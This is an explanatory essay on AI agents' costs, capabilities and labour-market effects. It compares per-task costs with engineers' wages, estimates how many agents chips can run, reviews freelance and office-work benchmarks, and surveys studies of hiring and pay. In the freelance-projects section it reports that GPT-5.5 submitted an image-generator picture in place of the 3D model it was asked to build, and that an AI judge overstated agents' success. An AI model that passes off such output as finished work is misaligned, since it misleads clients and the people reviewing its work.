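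A weaker model can cost less overall than the best one. The cheapest in the test, Hunyuan hy4, cost less than 4 dollars per attempt and solved about a fifth of the tasks. If an engineer spends an hour checking its work and then does whatever it failed to do, the average cost is about 897 dollars per task, 7 per cent less than having the engineer do everything. With GPT-6 Astra, the average is 1,022 dollars, which is more than the engineer would cost alone. But if each of hy4's failures also left an hour of tidying up, its saving would disappear. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) also argues that a cheaper run can raise the total bill when it leads to more rework.

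The middle of the price range looks better. GPT-5.6 Sol cost roughly 66 dollars per attempt, about a sixth as much as GPT-6 Astra, so with an hour of checking it needs to succeed only 19 per cent of the time. Even hy4 succeeds that often, and Sol performed much better.

### The cost of an agent's hour

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked in December 2025 how these costs change as agents improve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task (timed by how long people take) that it can complete half of the time. Ord divided the cost of a task at that length by the number of hours it takes a person, which gives a figure to compare with a wage. These are the results from one of METR's charts:

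| Worker | Hourly cost on easier tasks | Hourly cost near the limit of its ability |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |

A person's hourly cost stays about the same as tasks get longer, but an agent's rises steeply near the limit of the task length it can handle, where much more compute brings little improvement. Agents with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, when agents first managed tasks of a new length, few firms would pay the price.

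Ord warned that METR had based its price estimates for OpenAI's models on an older, expensive one. The method may also overstate the cost of a typical task, because the chart shows how agents perform under a given budget, and an agent that finishes early doesn't spend all of it. Based on the tokens GPT-5 typically used, Epoch AI estimated that an hour's debugging cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer.

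If the benchmark tasks do take an engineer eight hours, GPT-6 Astra costs about 105 dollars per hour of human work, not counting any checking, and hy4 costs less than 3 dollars. Ord's pattern therefore still seems to hold for the best model, though a firm that can accept more failures has much cheaper options.

### Falling prices and steady bills

The price of getting AI to perform at a given level is falling fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a fall of five- to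 tenfold a year, but also found that much of AI's progress had come from using more expensive models.

Other measures show smaller price falls. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) adjusts list prices for ability, speed and other features. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) makes a similar adjustment and also calculates the price of a completed task.

| What the price buys | Source | Fall per year |
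|---|---|---|
| A fixed test score, by the cheapest route | Emberson and Roodman | 92% |
| A fixed test score | Gundlach and colleagues | 80–90% |
| A token of constant quality | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 71% |
| A token of constant quality | Zhu | 52% |
| The average token that customers buy | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 17% |
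| A completed task | Zhu | None |

The last row shows the effect of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They use so many more tokens that the cost of a task stopped falling over the period Zhu could measure. Zhu's 52 per cent figure is uncertain, because leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the index by two thirds of its yearly fall.

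Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66 per cent in the first quarter after a model reaches it, but by only 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for new abilities until competitors catch up. Customers who always want the newest model therefore miss most of the decline. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the prices of flagship, mid-range and economy models have followed sharply different paths, and list prices for input range from 1 cent to 150 dollars per million tokens.

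A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that finishing real work also requires retries and a person to sign off on the result, and that this cost probably falls much more slowly. The worked example supports the objection. If the price of GPT-6 Astra's level of ability falls 13-fold in a year, an attempt will cost 31 dollars. With an hour of checking and the same success rate, a good result will cost 318 dollars, and checking will account for four fifths of that. Even with free compute, a good result would cost 253 dollars, and agents could get cheaper still only by succeeding more often or needing less checking.

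### How many copies the chips can run

A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Banerjee and colleagues treat training as a fixed cost divided by the number of times firms deploy the model. If training cost 2 billion dollars and the model did 200 million tasks, training would add 10 dollars to the cost of each task. Every new accountant, by contrast, has to learn accounting from the beginning. Epoch AI finds that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so companies need more and more customers to spread them over.

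In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many digital workers a company like OpenAI could run on the tasks its models could already do. It thought OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run models rather than develop them. From this and the number of ChatGPT messages, it estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal a person's day of work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens over eight hours. That implies OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so a day's work would need 800,000 to 8 million tokens and OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million.

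Dividing the same computing capacity by Epoch AI's estimate of the human brain's compute gives only about 100,000 workers. Restrepo's estimates are ten to a thousand times higher, which would lower the number. The brain's compute is a poor guide to what an agent needs for tasks it already does well, but it may be a better guide for tasks that agents still can't do.

OpenAI's capacity has since grown to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, up from the 1.1 million behind the earlier estimate. Epoch AI calculated the new figure from the electric power that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres. If nothing else changed, the 7 million workers would become about 11 million. Chips have also become better at running agents. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At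 Li's rate, 7 million workers would become 32 million within a year, provided that new models used no more compute per task than GPT-5 did. GPT-6 Astra's bills suggest that the best new models use more.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run worldwide from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips factories can make. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, chips made with the memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, each using one of the best models. Because agents can work all 168 hours of the week, they would match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion people.

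These figures count hours of running, including hours that agents spend failing. They also assume that the chips do nothing else, although companies need many of them for training. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, gives a far lower estimate of 6.8 million digital workers worldwide in early 2026. AI companies' annual revenue was then about 90 billion dollars, or roughly 13,000 dollars for each of those workers. The 6.8 million figure is closer to the number of workers customers were paying for, while Li and Bye estimate how many the hardware could run.

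More copies may not produce proportionately more work, either. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Trammell argued that millions of AI researchers could run into limits on how well anyone can divide up their work and combine the results.

### Chips, power and construction

Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that this capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Two obstacles to faster growth are memory and the packaging that joins it to processors. In 2025 the four largest chip designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of both, according to Epoch AI.

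Electricity is a separate limit on how many digital workers can run. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, now ranks hardware by how many coding agents it can serve per megawatt, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips do far better than the previous generation. Such improvements let a data centre with limited power run more digital workers without a new grid connection. Li and Bye also warn that construction delays could delay bringing chips online.

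If the best models became scarce, companies might ration them. Epoch AI expects that ordinary users would keep access to AI as capable as today's, because smaller, cheaper models quickly catch up with the best ones. A shortage would therefore protect workers who compete only with the newest models more than those who compete with older ones.

### Robots

A robot needs a body as well as compute, and a body can't be copied like software. Suppose a robot costs 60,000 dollars, lasts three years and needs 10,000 dollars of upkeep a year. If it works 5,000 hours a year, its body costs 6 dollars an hour, and compute adds 4 dollars, for a total of 10. If it works at half a person's speed, it costs 20 dollars to do what a person does in an hour. If it works only a single shift of 2,000 hours a year, that cost rises to 38 dollars, so a warehouse open day and night would buy one long before a small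 shop did.

Even if factories made a million such robots in the first year and doubled production every year, working robots would not outnumber the 160 million American workers until the eighth year. Estimates based on chips don't account for the time it takes to build robots, and they apply only to work that an agent can do through a computer.

### What firms pay

Prices for digital workers depend on more than what they cost to run. Arize, a company that sells software for AI developers, reports that a customer who fully used a 200-dollar monthly ChatGPT plan could consume 14,000 dollars' worth of tokens at list prices. Serving that customer would cost closer to 3,500 dollars, because list prices are about four times the cost of the computing. Light users had been subsidizing heavy ones, but that is hard to sustain with agents, which can use a thousand times as many tokens as an ordinary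 question.

In the worked example, GPT-6 Astra's attempt costs $397 at list price. If computing costs OpenAI a quarter of that, the attempt uses about $100 of computing, and OpenAI could cut the price substantially if a competitor forced it to.

A seller could instead set the price by the salary the agent replaces. In 2025, TweakTown's *OpenAI's AI agent workforce is coming* relayed a report that OpenAI was considering charging up to 20,000 dollars a month for an agent able to do PhD-level research. That is 240,000 dollars a year, which is what an employer with overheads of 30 per cent pays for someone on a salary of about 185,000 dollars. The report was second-hand and the price was not final, but a seller with few competitors would have good reason to charge this way.

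OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, is doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Spending that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so no ordinary company could budget for it for long.

### What the figures imply for wages

For the eight-hour computing task, Restrepo's compute-equivalent wage is about 105 dollars an hour at GPT-6 Astra's list price, close to what the engineer costs now. If the price of that ability falls 13-fold a year, the wage will be 8 dollars an hour in one year and about 60 cents in two. If the price of a completed task stays flat, as Zhu finds, the engineer's pay is much safer. The difference between these two measures of the same market matters more for wages than most of the theoretical disagreements do.

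Smith's argument from comparative advantage depends on compute prices staying high, which they will if demand keeps up with supply. Li and Bye's revenue figures give a rough test of whether it will. If a fifth of the computing capacity they expect served paying customers at today's prices, it would earn between 2.6 and 5.3 trillion dollars a year. AI companies would reach only about 1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. To sell that fifth for 1 trillion dollars, they would have to cut prices by 62 to 81 per cent.

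The number of digital workers is less alarming in the short run. Barnett's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect on wages if agents were perfect substitutes for people. Adding 700 million agents to the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, with no new factories or offices, would lower the average wage by 6 per cent, and adding 8 billion would lower it by a third. Office workers' wages would fall first and much further, because the agents would all be competing for their jobs.

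Over a longer period, growth in computing supports the pessimists' view. If machine compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Emberson reports for AI chips, it would match all human brains combined between 2032 and 2036, rather than around 2050 or 2060 as Restrepo's figures implied. That pace would be hard to sustain, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching a trillion dollars a year, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up the build-out further would require dramatic economic changes.

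## How well AI agents can do whole jobs today

The number of agents that the world's chips can run affects pay only if those agents can replace employees, and doing a job takes more than completing a list of tasks. An accountant who closes a company's books every month remembers that one supplier always bills late, phones a colleague when a figure looks odd, and notices without being asked that the lease on a new warehouse needs recording. She is also responsible for any errors. When people test an AI agent on accounting, they usually give it clear instructions and the right files, then grade its spreadsheet. The agent needs no memory of last year and no colleagues, and nobody loses money if it makes a mistake.

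In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) examined three tests of digital work. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Tests can also understate what AI can do, because a judge who sees the work once has to fail it over a detail that a client would normally ask to have changed.

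### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The projects cover 23 fields and came from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They include a 3D model of an engagement ring and an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours and cost the client 200 dollars, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the judges find the agent's work at least as good.

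When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores of newer models:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best at release | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

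Fable 5 earlier scored 16.1 per cent. American export controls interrupted that test after 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That was in July 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

Better models account for only part of the rise. The Center also gave the three newest models a better set-up. They had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 had a budget of 150 dollars per project, three times the usual limit. An employer could use the same set-up, so the scores are still a fair guide to what agents can do.

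Most of the work is still not good enough. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. No client would have accepted any of the three Fable 5 projects that the Center shows in detail. On the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of the model.

This kind of failure also affects who can check the work. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it to agree with the human judges on older models. The AI judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the true figure, and Opus 4.8's at 18.8 per cent. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but a firm that relied on it would have thought its agents two or three times as capable as they were. Catalini and colleagues expected AI checkers to miss the same mistakes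 as AI workers. The Center similarly explains that a proper check requires skilled use of professional software, which agents are worst at.

### Reports, spreadsheets and slides

Agents do far better at office documents. OpenAI's GDPval test covers 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and one by a model.

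In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45 per cent on spreadsheets and 48 per cent on slides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model matched or beat the expert about 74 per cent of the time. Ties count in the model's favour, so a model only as good as the expert would score above 50 per cent. If the two tied on a fifth of the tasks, for example, it would score 60 per cent. The Decoder also suspects that neat layout sways the graders even when the content is no better.

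Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, *GDPval-AA v2.1*, which rates models against one another instead of against people, so the ratings don't show how far any model is ahead of a person. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of nine points means winning about 51 comparisons out of 100. Firms that want this kind of work done can therefore choose between several nearly equal models.

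How can agents match experts at most documents and fail at five freelance projects in six? Many of the freelance projects need 3D models, video or sound, which agents have to produce with graphical software. Freelance projects also have many parts, and a client may reject the whole because of one bad part. Suppose a project has ten parts and the agent does each one acceptably with the same probability, independently of the others:

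| Chance that each part is acceptable | Chance that the whole project is |
|---|---|
| 69% | 2.4% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In this example, the success rate on each part must rise from about 69 to 83 per cent for the index to rise from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent. Another 14-point rise, to 97 per cent, would bring the success rate on the whole project to roughly 74 per cent.

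Steady progress on tasks can therefore look sudden to someone who buys whole projects. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found steady improvement across the board rather than abrupt jumps in a few areas. Their title suggests that workers will see the change coming, but the ten-part example gives a reason to doubt this, at least for workers whose customers judge only the finished product.

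### How long a task agents can finish

METR calculates an agent's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half of the time, by fitting a curve that relates its success to the logarithm of the time people need, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k measures how quickly success drops off as tasks get longer.

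In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that took a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By January 2026, the longest such time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If the faster pace lasted through 2026, the horizon would be longer than a working week by the end of the year. Early signs pointed that way. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a METR employee wrote that their mid-January forecasts about software already looked much too conservative a month later.

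An employer needs more than an even chance of success. Suppose an agent has a horizon of five hours and succeeds at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, which makes k about 0.86. The curve then gives:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 14% |

For a 99 per cent chance of success, the task would have to take a person only about a minute and a half. Most employees don't get 99 per cent of their work right at the first attempt either, but they usually notice when something has gone wrong. A reader of *METR time horizons now 10x year* pointed out that the horizons for 50 and 80 per cent success, which used to grow at the same rate, had begun to diverge. If that continues, the headline figure will increasingly overstate how much work a firm can hand over without checking.

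The longest time horizons are also based on few tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of longer tasks from 14 to 31. The people METR timed were mostly contractors, and an employee who already knew the software might have needed less time. A five-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take an employee less than five hours.

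Outside software, how long a task takes a person is a poorer guide to how hard it is for agents. On the freelance projects, agents' success did not fall as the work took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Current models can finish in a few minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Anthropic's January 2026 report on how people use Claude did find that success falls with task length, but Claude's users choose which tasks to give it, and the freelance projects include many that few of them would try.

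### Agents inside AI laboratories

AI companies have the best access to agents and staff who know how to use them. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's October securities filing, cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic also reported 45 times as much code per engineer per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Next Web gave Claude's share as about 80 per cent in its account of a June report. The share depends on which code one counts, and The Decoder's headline about the June report was already *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

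Writing code is only one part of an engineer's job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person managed Claude as an assistant, making most of the decisions about what to do while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew the subject better.

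Claude is starting to take over some of the planning as well. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's models did the rating, so the estimate depends on how well they can tell leading from helping. In another experiment, which looked at difficult points in real projects, Claude matched the researcher's judgement about the next step 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

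The company's research has sped up much less than its coding. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The weak-link argument explains how this can happen. If coding takes up a share c of a researcher's time and becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by

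1 ÷ (1 − c + c ÷ k).

If AI does half of the work 45 times as fast (c = 1/2, k = 45), research as a whole goes only 1.96 times as fast, because the other half, such as choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish, takes as long as before. The 45-fold figure measures code output rather than finished work, so the true k and the research speedup are probably lower.

Evidence from outside the companies is mostly indirect. The rise in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, described earlier, suggests that Anthropic is not unusual. METR has begun to estimate time savings from transcripts of coding agents' sessions, a method that could make different companies' figures comparable.

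### Robots in factories and kitchens

Jobs that need hands are further from full automation. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model for controlling robots that *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable yet. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time. One AI model kept track of the whole job while another moved the arms and hands.

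According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. If the 96 per cent is the success rate for each bracket, a shift of 1,000 brackets would leave about 40 mistakes for someone to find. Sorting brackets is also only one of a line worker's tasks.

Success rates are lower for less repetitive work. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results for the July 2026 version of the model. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 per cent of attempts, but installed one in only 36 per cent and used a dustpan successfully in 32 per cent. DeepMind tested the newer model on more than 200 tasks and found success rates 30 to 100 per cent higher than its earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task, but even doubling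 the dustpan rate would bring it only to 64 per cent.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control each joint directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained.

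Forecasts about robots have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the inventor of a test of household chores says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had assumed that spreading peanut butter or putting a key in a lock would require a sense of touch. But the robots learned each chore from a person who steered them through it hundreds of times. A new employee learns such chores from one demonstration, though a firm that has trained one robot can copy the skill to all the others.

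### What is left for people

The view that weak links will keep human labour scarce fits what AI agents do today. They write most of a laboratory's code while people still make most of the plans, and a client would still reject most of the agents' freelance projects. But the view also depends on the remaining gaps closing slowly, and at least for digital work they are closing fast. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the share of freelance projects that the best agent failed fell from 97.5 to about 84 per cent. Agents therefore learned to do about 14 per cent of the remaining projects in some eight months, or nearly 20 per cent a year. By comparison, Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business has automated 1.7 per cent of its remaining tasks a year since 1950.

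In Korinek and Suh's simulations, labour stops being scarce if automation stays above 18 per cent a year, but that rate is measured across all tasks in the economy. If remote work made up a third of the remaining tasks and machines made no progress on the others, the overall rate would be between 6 and 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent at which faster automation begins to slow wage growth. The comparison is rough because a freelance project combines many of the small tasks in their model, and better equipment for the agents produced some of the gain. It still suggests that wages now depend heavily on how soon robots improve.

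None of these tests covers anything like the delicate negotiations or dementia care that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing. The closest task to rewiring a building, another of their examples, was screwing in a light bulb, which the robot did successfully 36 per cent of the time.

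## What the data show about jobs and pay so far

A firm can hire fewer people long before an agent can do a whole job. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied 34.8 million American job advertisements and found that companies more exposed to AI agents had slowed their recruiting more than other companies, mainly for jobs below senior level.

### Job advertisements and the spread of agents

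Borri and colleagues measured agent use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2 per cent of the world's tokens. They counted tokens as agentic when the model's response ended with a call to an outside tool, such as a database or a program that runs code. By that count, agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 8.5 per cent in September 2025 to 76.8 per cent a year later.

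The records don't show which companies the customers work for, so Borri and colleagues inferred each company's exposure from its share price. They fitted this equation to 26 weeks of data at a time:

weekly return on the shares = a + β × growth in agentic tokens + m × return on the whole market + error.

β measures the company's exposure to growth in the use of agents. If its shares tend to gain 1 per cent, beyond what the market explains, in a week when the use of agents grows by 36 per cent (a typical swing), its β is about 0.03. If its shares do no better in such weeks, its β is zero.

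This method relies on investors as a group knowing which companies agents will change. It doesn't show why the shares rise, since investors might expect a company to save on wages or to sell more. As a check, Borri and colleagues searched companies' official filings and found that more exposed companies were more likely to mention AI agents over the following six months.

The reported results are for a company one standard deviation more exposed than average, which makes it more exposed than roughly five companies in six. Growth in its job advertisements was 2.11 percentage points lower over the following six months and 3.20 points lower over nine.

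Share prices and hiring could both reflect something else, such as a company's prospects. Borri and colleagues therefore also studied the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, using each company's exposure from three days earlier. Before the release, advertising by more and less exposed companies had followed similar paths. Afterwards the more exposed companies fell behind, and a gap of one standard deviation in exposure meant 4.73 points less growth over six months. The gap is 4.15 points after accounting for exposure to AI use in general, or about 82 fewer advertisements out of 2,000 for an average company. It differs greatly between kinds of job:

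| Type of job advertised | Difference in six-month growth for a more exposed company (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Senior | −0.4 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Not senior | −4.5 |
| Six or more years' experience | +1.5 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Up to five years' experience | −4.9 |
| Expects the use of AI tools | −0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Does not mention AI tools | −5.2 |

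Job advertisements measure hiring imperfectly, since firms sometimes advertise without hiring and sometimes hire without advertising. The study covers only companies listed on the stock market, which placed about 18 per cent of the advertisements in the full database. A β estimated from 26 weeks of share prices is imprecise, and it alone explains less than 1 per cent of the differences between companies in advertising growth.

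Two results fit poorly with the idea that agents are replacing junior staff. The fall was largest in health care and too small to detect in high technology, although coding is the work agents do best. Use of closed models, such as Claude and GPT, predicted fewer job advertisements, but use of open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not. One possible explanation is that β partly captures investors' reactions to news about the big AI companies, which could affect share prices for reasons unrelated to work.

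### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records instead of job advertisements. The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The August 2026 version of the study includes data through June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and compares employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

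Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is now 19 per cent lower than if it had also grown by 10 per cent (89 instead of 110, from a starting level of 100). With data up to July 2025, the gap was 15 per cent. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups was about 10 per cent higher than in 2022.

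The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, as those already in them have not been leaving or losing them more often than before. The declines are steepest in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and absent where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the kind of knowledge taught in courses and textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has, while experienced staff also have tacit knowledge.

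Accounting for education weakens the case that AI is the cause. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 per cent to 9. Either something else, such as schooling lost to the pandemic, has hurt young graduates, or AI affects jobs because they rely on what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment hides part of its effect.

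The timing also makes it harder to attribute the decline to AI, because young people's employment in exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and was already falling before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the fall since the mid-2020 peak at about 30 percentage points, of which the first 13 only undid the boom. The other 17 took exposed jobs below where they were before the boom, and the gap kept growing for more than three years, which a return to normal wouldn't explain.

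According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, Iscenko and Curto Millet found that advertisements for jobs exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and attributed the fall to rising interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied in February 2026 that interest rates poorly explain a decline centred on entry-level hiring. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI, and adjusting for that sensitivity leaves the 18 per cent gap unchanged.

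The most serious doubt is whether the pattern holds outside ADP's customers, who are larger than the average employer. In the ADP records, young people's employment grew 13 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a much broader government survey, the gap was 2 points, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations than in others. The evidence for a decline is therefore good for office work in private firms but poor for the country as a whole. Young people may also have found similar work at smaller firms that ADP's sample leaves out.

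### Studies that find little or no change

The Budget Lab at Yale University studies the workforce as a whole. Its researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the jobs at greatest risk should employ a shrinking share of workers. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reported that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widespread. In its 14 October 2026 update, the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

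This result is compatible with a real loss of jobs among young people. In the ADP records, people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of all workers, and 57 per cent of them had exposed jobs in 2022. An 11 per cent fall in those jobs removes at most 0.6 per cent of total employment, which is easy to miss in a national survey. Growth in less exposed jobs also made up for most of the loss, so young people's total employment fell only 2 per cent, while employment in every older group grew, by up to 11 per cent.

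Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, had better information on who used AI. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 1 per cent. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their time. The study is strong evidence about chatbots in their first two years, but it ended before agents were in wide use. It also followed people who had jobs, so it provides little evidence about people whom firms decided not to hire.

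*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses data up to August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate. Graduates' unemployment is normally nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when a new class starts looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but this wider measure didn't rise significantly over time either.

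Unemployment is a narrow measure, though, because a computing graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by subject. Among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Such losses in some subjects might barely change the unemployment rate for all graduates.

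### Pay

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, find that employers have cut back on pay instead of jobs. Both work at Apollo, an investment firm, and the study is not academic research. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do. They estimate that after 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no detectable change in employment. They put the lost pay at 28 billion dollars a year across 5.8 million workers.

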